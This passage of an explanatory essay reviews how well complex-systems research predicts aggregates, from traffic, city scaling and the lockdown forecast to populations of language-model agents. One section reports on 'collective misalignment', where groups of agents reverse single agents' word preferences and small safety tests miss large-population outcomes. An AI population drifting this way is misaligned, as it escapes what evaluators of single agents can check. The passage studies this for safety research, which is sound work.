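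*L* can't grow without limit, because a popular road becomes slow and drivers leave it. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. If ε is 0.1 and *L* stays between −10 and 10, the average difference over 10,000 days is at most 0.02 minutes. When delays rise in proportion to traffic, equal average delays mean that the average share equals the equilibrium share.

In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues proved the same result for a much wider family of learning rules. An observer can therefore predict the average without knowing exactly how the drivers learn.

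Drivers can still waste a lot of time even when traffic is evenly split on average. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time on each road in minutes equals the number of drivers on it. If they split evenly, everyone takes 50 minutes. If the split alternates between 20–80 and 80–20, each road still has 50 drivers on average, but the average journey takes 68 minutes.

### The condition

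Adaptation should produce a predictable average if a stable pressure pushes the aggregate back towards one value and the learning rule stays fixed. The traffic proof uses both conditions. Crowding provides the pressure, and the fixed rule ensures that *L* changes only in response to delays. The random games have a fixed rule but no such pressure on any single aggregate. The evolving agents of Fogel and colleagues faced such a pressure, but they kept changing the models they used to respond to it.

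Replacing the agents can break the second part of the condition. Suppose the drivers use navigation programs, and every ten days a company releases a version that favours the first road, which raises *L* by 5. A single release would not change the long-run average. But repeated releases raise *L* by an average of 0.5 a day, and with ε = 0.1, delays can cancel this only if the first road is on average five minutes slower than the second. Only someone who knows about the releases could still predict the average. Someone with only the traffic records would see that one road is always slower and that drivers don't seem to learn from this.

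## How well has research on complex adaptive systems predicted aggregates?

The bar and traffic models belong to a larger field, the study of complex adaptive systems. Such systems, which include economies, ecosystems, immune systems and cities, have many components that influence each other and change their rules for responding as they gain experience. The field's best-known centre is the Santa Fe Institute, which a group of scientists founded in New Mexico in 1984. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, supplied many of the field's ideas. He had already invented genetic algorithms, programs that improve by copying, mixing and mutating their best solutions.

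Holland expected very different adaptive systems to follow common principles. In *Hidden Order* (1995), he hoped these principles would help people find "lever points", where a small intervention produces a large and lasting change. Such a theory would be useful to anyone who wants to steer a population of AI agents without understanding each agent.

The field's claims vary in how likely they are to be right by luck. If unrest is as likely to rise as to fall, a guess that it will rise has a 50% chance of being right. If a fall in national output could plausibly be anything between 10% and 35%, a random guess lands within one percentage point of the truth about 8% of the time. Other claims concern the shape of a distribution, or warn that a system is close to a threshold. A successful claim of any kind is stronger evidence if the forecaster published it before the outcome, it beat a simple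 benchmark such as "next year will be like this year", and somebody else scored it.

### Power laws in networks

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that many real networks are scale-free. This means that the share of nodes with *k* links falls as a power law,

*p*(*k*) ∝ *k*^(−α),

often with α between 2 and 3. If α is 2.5, nodes with 100 links are about 316 times rarer than nodes with 10.

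Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested for scale-free structure in nearly 1,000 social, biological, technological and informational networks. They fitted a power law to each network, checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, which can look similar over a limited range. Only 4% of the networks showed the strongest evidence of scale-free structure, and 52% showed the weakest.

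These percentages depend on how closely a network has to follow the formula. *A Bayesian model for sparse graphs with flexible degree distribution* (2018) accepts that scale-free networks may be rarer than previously thought. But it argues that a finite network can differ greatly from a pure power law even if the process that generated it would produce one at infinite size, so a strict test is likely to reject it wrongly. *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a definition that allows any deviation that leaves the exponent of the far tail unchanged, and finds that scale-free networks are not rare by that definition.

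Both sides may be right, but the looser definition makes the claim much less useful for prediction, because that definition concerns what happens as *k* grows without limit. In an infinitely large network with α between 2 and 3, a disease can in theory spread however rarely people pass it on. In a school of 1,000 pupils, nobody can have more than 999 contacts, and a disease that is passed on rarely enough will die out. Someone predicting an outbreak there should count the contacts and needn't settle whether the network is scale-free.

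### Where does a city end?

A similar dispute concerns cities. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that many properties of a city follow from its population *N*:

*Y* = *Y*₀*N*^β.

They found β above 1 for quantities such as wages and patents. At the benchmark of β = 1, output per person is the same in every city. If β is 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person.

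β depends on where the researcher draws the city's boundary. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents and an output of 100, while a city has 1,000,000 residents and an output of 1,400. β is then about 1.15. But if 400,000 of the city's workers live just outside the boundary, counting them raises its population to 1,400,000 and leaves its output at 1,400. The city then has 14 times the town's population and output, so β is exactly 1.

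*Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) examined this in England and Wales by building cities out of small statistical units in many different ways. Most indicators grew in proportion to population wherever the boundaries were drawn. For some others, the exponent was above 1 with some boundaries and below 1 with others. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) calls this a serious problem, because it matters whether the exponent is above or below 1, even though its exact value isn't critical. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) also found different results for cities defined by their physical form and cities defined by how people use them. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the choice of statistical method can affect the exponent.

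A planner who asks whether large cities are greener than small ones may therefore get an answer that depends mostly on how cities are defined. Knowing how output changes with population under one fixed definition would still be useful, but it would describe only one set of cities and fall well short of a universal law.

### Warnings of a tipping point

Researchers can look for an approaching threshold without knowing anything about a system's components, by measuring how slowly the system recovers from small disturbances. In the mean-field magnet with *J* = 1, a small tilt shrinks by half each round at *T* = 2 but by only about 5% at *T* = 1.05, just above the threshold. Many other systems also recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point.

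Suppose a system's deviation from its normal level shrinks each day to a fraction φ of what it was, and a new random shock with variance σ² then hits it. The correlation between one day and the next is φ, and the variance of the deviation is

σ²/(1 − φ²).

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². An observer can therefore look for rising correlation and variance in records of a single aggregate, such as the amount of algae in a lake.

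In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported a test on a whole lake. They gradually added predatory fish until the food web changed, and monitored a nearby lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete. This is good evidence that the signals exist, though the researchers knew in advance which lake would change.

A forecaster usually doesn't know this, and the signals also have other causes. If the shocks double in size, the variance quadruples even though the system is no closer to its threshold. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that studying only systems that collapsed is also misleading. They simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point, and common indicators gave false alarms unusually often.

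False alarms matter most when collapses are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 lakes are about to tip, and an indicator flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest. It flags 16 lakes that are about to tip and 98 that aren't, so only 14% of the alarms are real. A system can also tip without warning if one large shock pushes it over.

### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, claims that the way prices grow during a bubble shows roughly when it will end. In his theory, investors imitate each other and the price grows faster and faster. If the price took 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on, it would become infinite after 24 months, so the growth has to stop before then.

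Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, set out to test this with forecasts that nobody could revise afterwards. In November and December 2009 they identified four bubbles and published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. They released the forecasts themselves on 3 May 2010. This procedure proves that a forecast existed without revealing its contents to traders, so the forecast can't affect the asset's price before its release. The team promised to report failures as well as successes.

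The design is better than that of most tests in this field, but the sample is small. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) describes the second round, which covered seven bubbles and gave a range of likely end dates for four of them. If each range covered a quarter of the period in which the bubble could end, someone guessing at random would get at least three of the four right about 5% of the time, so even three successes would be only moderate evidence. The scoring also involves judgement. The researchers published their own final analysis of the first four bubbles, and they point out that "bubble" has no agreed working definition, so outsiders cannot easily check when one has ended.

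### A forecast of unrest

In 2010 Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. In his theory, unrest results from three pressures that build up slowly: falling living standards, competition among too many would-be members of the elite, and a weak state. The Political Stress Indicator multiplies them:

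Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD.

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) depends on wages, urbanization and the share of people in their twenties. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) depends on the number and incomes of the elite, and state fiscal distress (SFD) depends on public debt and distrust of the government. Because the three terms are multiplied together, a 25% rise in each nearly doubles the result.

*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) compared a 2010 forecast of rising unrest with a database of protests and riots up to 2018. Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010 and increased sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction, since violent unrest had been declining in these countries for 25 to 40 years.

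The forecast succeeded, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. It gave a direction but no amount, and Turchin helped choose the measure when he scored it. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States outnumbered riots by five to one. Turchin and Korotayev checked the database's riot count against an independent one only up to 2010, so a change in how the database records events could explain part of the later jump.

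The theory's mechanism has done worse. Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, tested its causal steps on US data and found that they did not hold. According to the theory, wages fell relative to output per person because there were too many workers. In the estimates she cites, automation accounts for 63% of the variance in wages between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for around 11%. Elite incomes also kept rising as relative wages fell, whereas under the theory they should have risen and then declined.

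Turchin may therefore have predicted unrest correctly but misidentified its causes. The mistake would matter mainly to a government that wants to prevent unrest, because the theory points to the number of workers, while Georgescu's evidence points to education and technology.

Independent tests of this kind are rare. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews 127 works in Turchin's field. Of the 35 on this theory, 16 apply it to a case and only two test it. Most of the applications report that the theory fits without specifying what a poor fit would be.

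### Britain's lockdown

The field's most impressive forecast came during the pandemic. On 21 May 2020, a group based mainly in Oxford predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The official estimate of the fall was 22.1%. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median forecast of other institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6%, and that the Bank of England forecast a fall of 30%.

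Pichler and colleagues' model divides the economy into 55 industries that buy from each other, keep inventories, and produce as much as their workers and supplies allow. Its main innovation is to use industry analysts' judgments of whether each industry could keep going for two months without each of its inputs. Some standard models treat every input as essential, so closing restaurants would stop steel production, because steel companies buy meals for their staff and clients. Other models let firms substitute inputs so freely that steelmakers could replace iron with restaurant meals.

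The researchers later tried to find out how much of their success was luck. They ran the model with 30 combinations of assumptions about which businesses had to close and how firms cope without supplies. The model predicted an almost complete collapse of the economy when they assumed severe closures and treated every input as essential, and far too small a recession when they assumed mild closures and easy substitution. Their original assumptions predicted total output about as well as any they could have chosen with hindsight. That suggests sound judgement, though a single recession can't show whether the model would work in the next one.

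The forecast was also easier than its date suggests, because by 21 May the quarter was more than half over and the group knew which businesses were closed. Averaging the other two forecasts would have given a fall of 23.3%, an error of only 1.2 percentage points. Still, the model beat both of those forecasts, and it matters little that the forecasters scored their own work, because anyone can check the comparison against official statistics.

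The original forecast was off by an average of 14 percentage points for individual industries but by only 0.6 points for the total, so errors in different industries must have largely cancelled out. The revised model was particularly inaccurate for vehicle manufacturing and air transport.

The model isn't a pure macro-level theory, because it needed the analysts' answers to get the total right, and those answers are a rough measurement of each industry's response rule. It supports the modest claim that measured response rules can replace knowledge of internal mechanisms, since nobody had to study how any firm makes its decisions.

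### Nine million simulated Austrians

Agent-based models simulate a system's components individually. Economists long used them mostly to reproduce stylized facts, but *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) describes a recent shift towards forecasting actual figures. The model in Poledna, Miess and colleagues' *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023) led this shift. It simulates all of Austria's nearly nine million residents, along with its firms and public bodies, using simple rules of thumb for their behaviour.

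Poledna and colleagues started the model in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it 500 times from each start, and compared the average with what happened over the next three years. They tested four other models the same way. The simplest, an autoregression, predicts a variable's growth from its own growth in the previous quarter. A vector autoregression predicts eight aggregates from each other, and an error-correction model also uses long-run relations between them. The fourth is a DSGE model of the type central banks use. The table gives the typical error in GDP forecasts, roughly in percent, converted from the relative figures Poledna and colleagues report.

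| Model | One quarter ahead | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| Simple autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| Error-correction model | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |

In forecasts three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was about half that of the vector autoregression. But the vector autoregression was a weak benchmark, and a simple autoregression did as well as the agent-based model. The simulated Austrians in the agent-based model use simple autoregressions to form their expectations, which may partly explain the similar performance. The error-correction model, which uses only aggregates, had the smallest errors for GDP but was worse than the agent-based model for inflation and government consumption.

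Few of these differences are statistically significant. Even the halved error at three years could easily be chance, because a decade contains only about three separate three-year periods. These were also not true forecasts, because Poledna and colleagues used revised data, and some of the tables the model needs appear four to five years late.

Simulating every resident therefore didn't make GDP forecasts more accurate in a fairly calm decade. It did allow forecasts for separate industries, which the simple autoregression can't provide. The model might also be more useful in a crisis. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that standard models usually approximate the economy near its normal state and so suppress the feedback loops that cause crises. The years from 2010 to 2019 fell between two crashes, so they offered little opportunity to test this.

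### Unpredictable people, predictable averages

Predicting a society may seem hopeless if researchers can't predict individuals. The best evidence on predicting individuals comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams predicted six outcomes in the lives of American families, and the organizers scored the predictions on data the teams had not seen. This was a stricter test than any of the forecasts above faced.

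One task was to predict children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 pieces of information collected between birth and age nine. The best entry had an *R*² of 0.19, where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Its typical error was only 10% smaller than that of predicting the average. Salganik and colleagues found that the best entries were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

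To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. The algorithm predicted that one boy, Charles, would have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75 because he was attending online school from the basement that term and playing video games. Learning error arises when the algorithm is wrong about the average for a group of people who look identical in the data.

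A forecast of an average can be accurate despite a lot of irreducible error, but only if the learning error is small. The algorithm predicted 3.04 for Lola, who had unusually helpful relatives and neighbours, but she got 3.75, which was 0.71 higher. Its prediction for Charles was 1.40 too high, so its prediction for their average was off by only about 0.35. If the errors for individual children are independent and typically 0.6, the predicted average for 10,000 children will typically be off by 0.006.

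Turchin defends his forecasts similarly, by comparing people to molecules whose chaotic motion gives rise to the laws of thermodynamics. But averaging over people doesn't remove errors they all share, and the same is true of AI agents that run on the same model. A forecaster predicting output in May 2020 needed to know about the lockdown, even if they didn't need to know which workers would fall ill.

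### Is understanding enough?

Many researchers in the field reply that forecasting was never the main aim. In 2008 Joshua Epstein, a leading builder of agent-based models, listed 16 reasons other than prediction to build a model. He gave the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes although nobody can use it to predict when the next one will happen. Turchin similarly argues that the limits of weather forecasts have never disqualified hydrodynamics as a science. He and Korotayev add that historical processes are slow and researchers can't experiment on them, so theories of history have to be tested mainly by "retrodiction", which means predicting past events that the researchers haven't yet examined.

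This defence is reasonable, but plate tectonics does predict where most earthquakes will occur, and engineers have tested hydrodynamics extensively in pipes and wind tunnels. A theory that explains events without predicting their dates still has to predict something that could turn out to be false. Retrodiction can provide such tests if researchers say beforehand what would count against the theory, but the review of Turchin's field found that this was uncommon.

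If this defence is right and the field offers only understanding, it can't replace knowledge of the components when someone needs a prediction. A model that shows how herding could cause a crash may be enlightening, but someone deciding whether to halt trading needs to know how likely a crash is and whether a halt would prevent it.

### Which kinds of claim have held up

| Claim | Type | Made in advance? | Simple benchmark | Who scored it |
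|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks are scale-free | Distribution | No | Log-normal and other distributions | Other researchers |
| Cities follow universal scaling laws | Exponent | No | Growth in proportion to population | Other researchers |
| Bubbles will end within given dates | Dated event | Yes | Chance | The forecasters |
| Unrest will grow after 2010 | Direction | Yes | Continued decline | The forecasters |
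| British output will fall by 21.5% | Number | Yes, during the quarter | Other institutions' forecasts | The forecasters, against official data |
| Austrian GDP | Number | No, past data | Simple autoregression | The forecasters |

Loose claims about distributions have held up best. Many networks have a few nodes with far more links than the rest, whether or not the tail follows a power law. Precise exponents have usually changed when researchers changed the definition or method, and the clearest exception is the square-root law for large orders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The one bold forecast of a direction was correct, but its explanation is in doubt. Early-warning signals have a sound theoretical basis and worked in a lake, but their false-alarm rate is unknown in most systems where people would want to use them.

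Numerical forecasts have been good when forecasters knew what shock had hit the system and had at least roughly measured how its parts respond. In ordinary times, extrapolating from the last quarter worked about as well as simulating nine million people.

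## Do populations of AI agents follow simple laws?

Researchers can run the same population of AI agents thousands of times, changing one thing each time, which they can't do with a recession. Several groups have now run such experiments, mostly using models borrowed from physics. They found simple formulas for how agents influence each other, but the numbers in those formulas differ between language models.

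### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent in a group one of two opinions that had no content, such as "Opinion A". At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again. If *m* is the average opinion, from −1 to 1, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh(β*m*)).

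A spin in the mean-field magnet follows the same rule. De Marzo and his co-authors call β the majority force. If 60% of the group holds the first opinion, *m* is 0.2. With β = 2, an agent picks that opinion 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the agent picks it 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink.

The formula fitted nine of the ten language models tested in groups of 50. β varied between models, and for most it fell as the group grew. A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. By this measure, the largest group that could do this was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge could agree in larger groups.

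Itkin argues that this apparent law of social behaviour is mostly about reading long lists. GPT-4o followed large majorities at any group size and lost track only of narrow ones. When he added a tally of the two opinions to the prompt, β stopped falling. Yet GPT-4o could already identify the more common opinion when asked directly, so it apparently doesn't use the count unless the prompt supplies it. If so, a platform could remove the limit on group size by displaying totals.

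The limit is also uncertain. Itkin puts it at about 900 for GPT-4o instead of 80, partly because he uses a threshold of β = 1.

### Agreement without influence

Agents can also agree because they started with the same preference. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two causes. He placed copies of a small language model on a square grid and gave each a state, yes or no. An agent saw the states of its four neighbours, and the prompt asked, "What state would you like to have?" He then fitted

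ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = 2(*h* + *Jk*),

where *P* is the probability of answering yes and *k* is the number of neighbours in the yes state minus the number in the no state. *J* measures the neighbours' influence and *h* the agent's own preference.

In all three models De Nobili tested, *h* was much larger than *J*. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness setting, *h* was about 2.8 and *J* about 0.35. At those values, an agent whose four neighbours are all in the no state (*k* = −4) still answers yes 94% of the time. For Phi-4-mini, *J* was close to zero throughout. He concludes that agreement among such agents is no better evidence than one agent giving the same answer many times.

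He also looked for universality. As the randomness setting rises, the grid goes from order to disorder, and fluctuations peak in between. In a flat magnet, the height of this peak grows as the grid's side length to the power 1.75. If the agents belonged to a single universality class, this power would be the same for all three models, but it was 1.02, 1.75 and 2.01. Doubling the side would therefore roughly double the peak for one model and quadruple it for another.

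The model whose exponent matched the magnet's was Phi-4-mini, but its agents ignored their neighbours, so De Nobili treats the match as a coincidence. A researcher who had measured only the exponent would probably have concluded that its agents behave like spins.

The grids were small, with at most 35 agents on a side. De Nobili reports that different wording can dramatically change the balance between *h* and *J*, and his prompt gives an agent no reason to take its neighbours' views into account.

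### Ten thousand communities

El and colleagues gave their agents more reason to listen to each other. They analysed 9,600 communities of 32 agents, and each community discussed one question for eight rounds. Some questions were maths problems with two possible answers, and others were political statements to accept or reject. Each agent had the profile of a real person for political questions, or the worked solution to a different problem for maths questions. In each round, agents sent their neighbours a short message with their position and one supporting reason. Some ties between neighbours were friendly and others unfriendly, and each agent received friendly and unfriendly neighbours' messages in separate inboxes.

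The model for predicting an agent's next opinion extends the magnet:

*P* = σ[(β₀ + β₊)*F* + (β₀ − β₋)*U* + *g*], with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*F* is the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions, each +1 or −1, and *U* is the same sum for unfriendly neighbours. The three couplings are β₀, the pull of any neighbour, β₊, the extra pull of a friendly one, and β₋, the push of an unfriendly one. The agent's own leaning, *g*, is calculated from a numerical summary of its profile and the question. The formula for *g* has many fitted weights, so the law has many more parameters than the three couplings.

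Most agents keep their opinion in most rounds. If 90% do, a rule that always predicts "no change" is right 90% of the time without being fitted to any data. El and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy separately for four cases, defined by whether the agent changed its opinion and which opinion it ended up with, and then averaged the four results. On this measure, "no change" scores 50% for a single step. The table gives results on questions that the researchers had not used for fitting. In a rollout, the model predicts all eight rounds from the initial opinions alone.

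| Questions and language model | Three couplings, one step | Mean-field, one step | Three couplings, rollout | Mean-field, rollout | "No change", rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, GPT-4o-mini | 86.0 | 57.9 | 76.2 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Political, Gemma 3n | 75.4 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 59.3 |
| Political, Qwen3.5 9B | 81.2 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| Political, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4 | 54.9 | 68.4 | 56.8 | 63.2 |
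| Maths, GPT-4o-mini | 86.2 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Maths, Gemma 3n | 80.5 | 72.6 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5 9B | 86.3 | 73.6 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 53.9 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 61.2 | 57.0 |

The three-coupling model predicts very well one step ahead, but over eight rounds it beats the assumption that nobody ever changes their mind by only 5 to 13 points.

The mean-field columns matter most for macro-level theories. In the mean-field version, each agent has its own leaning and otherwise responds only to the community's average opinion. The three-coupling model is not a macro-level theory in this sense, since it tracks every agent and needs a map of who is connected to whom. The map improves predictions by between 7 and 28 points over one step, but by less than two points for Gemma and Llama in rollouts on maths questions, where a forecaster could do almost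 as well without it. The unfriendly ties probably put the mean-field version at a disadvantage, because an average can't represent neighbours who influence an agent in opposite directions.

The approach also worked in communities unlike those used for fitting. With GPT-4o-mini, one-step accuracy was between 85% and 98% on new networks, including three kinds not used in fitting. El and colleagues also built communities of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. There, the same formula was 81.9% accurate on political questions and 80.0% on maths. In rollouts, its accuracy was 70.4% and 67.4%, respectively.

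### Right about groups, wrong about individuals

El and colleagues also sorted communities by how they began and ended. Some kept their initial majority, some overturned it, and others started or finished evenly split. Simulations with the fitted model reproduced the share of each type with an average error of about 3 percentage points for maths questions and 5 for political ones. The largest error was about 10 points.

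The same simulations contained too many individuals who kept changing their minds. These errors largely cancelled out in the totals, much as errors for separate industries did in the forecast of Britain's lockdown. The model also got the mix of outcomes right, but not which community would have which outcome. Individual communities' outcomes may be impossible to predict, because communities with identical agents, ties and questions often ended differently when El and colleagues reran them.

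The fitted couplings partly explain the results. In all four language models, friendly neighbours drew agents towards their opinions more strongly than unfriendly neighbours drove them away, which favours agreement over a lasting split into two camps. The communities were also on the ordered side of the magnet's threshold, where weak opinions grow stronger.

But the numbers differ a lot between language models. On political questions, the total weight of a friendly neighbour, β₀ + β₊, was 3.00 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for Gemma. The weight of an unfriendly neighbour was −0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and +0.20 for Gemma. GPT-4o-mini agents therefore moved away from the views of unfriendly neighbours, while Gemma agents moved slightly towards them. Someone who assumed that one model behaved like the other would get even the direction of this effect wrong.

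The setting matters as well as the model. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both this study and De Nobili's. On the grid, its agents mostly followed their own preference. In the communities, a version of the formula that left out neighbours' influence predicted its agents' opinions no better than chance. The two studies measured neighbours' influence differently, but the most likely explanation is that agents respond more to neighbours who give reasons. If so, a coupling describes a language model in a particular situation, and has to be measured again when the prompt changes.

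Communication usually helped on maths questions. Communities switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse, and neighbours with the correct answer had more influence. To show this, El and colleagues had to give their formula the correct answers, so this version can't forecast a discussion whose answer nobody knows. The formula also leaves out the content of the messages. Agents with the correct answer presumably give better reasons, but a coupling can only measure their influence, not explain it. On political questions, opinions drifted to the right with three of the four language models.

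### When groups reverse their members' preferences

Testing a single agent may not reveal what a group of its copies will do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the naming game. Two agents meet at random, and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the rules don't favour either word.

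The experiments used 11 pairs of words and four language models, with every agent in a population running on the same model. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Agents of all four models started with almost no preference between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

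A reversal is possible because a new agent's choice shows only how it responds to an empty memory. Suppose new agents pick word A 60% of the time. In the first round, 36% of meetings then match on A, 16% match on B and 48% don't match. If agents repeat a successful word 90% of the time but pick B 70% of the time after a mismatch, the share choosing A in the next round is

0.36 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 48%.

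A has lost its majority after one meeting, although every new agent prefers it.

Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. In small groups, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A safety test on 24 agents could therefore produce either outcome even when a population of 10,000 would always reach the same one.

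Flint and colleagues explain this with a mean-field theory, but a more detailed one than the magnet's. An agent can have 1,365 different memories of up to five meetings. For each language model and pair of words, they recorded the probability of choosing each word given every one of these memories. If *x*<sub>k</sub> is the share of agents with memory *k*, then in a very large population

d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>*P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*).

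Here *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*, calculated from the recorded probabilities. The equation accounts for which word large populations settle on, and for cases where they don't settle on one. Large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more", and according to the theory, agreement on either word is unstable.

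The theory needed the measured response rules, because knowing the rules of the game and a typical agent's first choice was not enough. It did not need an account of how the network computes its choices. The standard theory of the naming game gives each agent a fixed preference and predicts only that groups will strengthen the preference their members already have. It cannot produce the new preferences or the reversals.

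Few real systems allow such a complete measurement. The game has 1,365 possible inputs, but an agent that reads free text has more than anyone could list. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents sent each other short explanations, and the effect of group size remained. They have not yet determined whether reversals also occur in that version.

### What each agent sees

Itkin claims that a shared signal lets one average agent represent a population. He tested this in a simulated economy where DeepSeek made decisions about spending and work. When all agents saw one shared figure, the error did shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*.

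Adding agents stopped reducing the error when agents belonged to communities that each misjudged the figure in their own way. With ten communities, there are only ten independent errors to average, whether the population is 1,000 agents or 100,000. Counting each community separately fixed the model. When agents react to their neighbours, the error depends on how they are connected, and in one simulated society it grew with the population.

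Private misjudgements averaged out for spending, where DeepSeek's response was close to a straight line, but for work decisions the response levelled off and the error stayed at 0.018 as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200. This contradicted two of Itkin's five predictions for those decisions. He later calculated that the curve in the response should produce an error of that size. He repeated the test on 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies, and the main predictions held for 12. He stored his predictions in his own repository together with the results, so outsiders can't confirm that he made the predictions first.

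If he is right, a platform's designers partly decide whether a simple theory of it will work. They can give every agent the same signal through a single list of trending posts, or tailor the feed to each community.

### A law that coin tosses obey

Some regularities in these simulations don't depend on how the agents make decisions. EconAgent is a simulated economy in which a GPT model decides each month whether each household works and how much it spends. The EconAgent paper reports that the simulation reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the households' decisions to work with coin tosses and got −0.998. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. If every worker produces 10 units, 90 workers produce 900 and 80 produce 800, regardless of how they decided whether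 to work.

The same simulation's Phillips curve did depend on behaviour. The published correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.619. When Itkin fitted his stand-in to DeepSeek's decisions, he got −0.73 with an instruction to reason first in the prompt and −0.43 without it. When he also described inflation in stronger language, the figures were −0.66 and +0.04, so leaving out that one instruction was enough to remove the Phillips curve.

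His check is easy to run, and it would be sensible to apply it to any supposed law of AI agents. If agents that choose at random also obey the law, the law isn't evidence about how AI agents behave.

### Do agents settle like molecules?

*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the "first discovery of a macroscopic physical law in LLM generative dynamics" that doesn't depend on the model. The law is detailed balance, which means that in the long run, moves between any two states are equally frequent in both directions.

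Suppose an agent repeatedly revises a text by switching between drafts A, B and C. If it goes from A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.6 each, and makes the reverse moves with probability 0.4 each, it goes round the cycle more often in one direction than the other, so detailed balance fails. If detailed balance holds, each draft has something like an energy, and the agent tends to move towards drafts with low energy. Gibbs's rule for molecules could then predict how often the agent produces each draft.

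The claim concerns the successive outputs of a single agent, so it wouldn't automatically extend to a population. Suppose agent 1 copies agent 2, agent 2 copies agent 3, and agent 3 takes the opposite view to agent 1. Each agent would settle if the one it watches did, but all three can never settle together. De Nobili doubts that his grids satisfy detailed balance, because grids with odd side lengths behaved differently from grids with even ones in a way he wouldn't expect at equilibrium. The supplement to *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* describes an agent built to show that the law can fail when the agent's states have no specific meaning. For now, detailed balance is an interesting observation about a few agents and not an established law of AI systems.

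### Agents outside the laboratory

Moltbook is the largest test outside simulations. De Marzo and colleagues studied the site and found many patterns familiar from human platforms. A few posts attract huge discussions, most attract almost none, and a few communities receive most of the posts.

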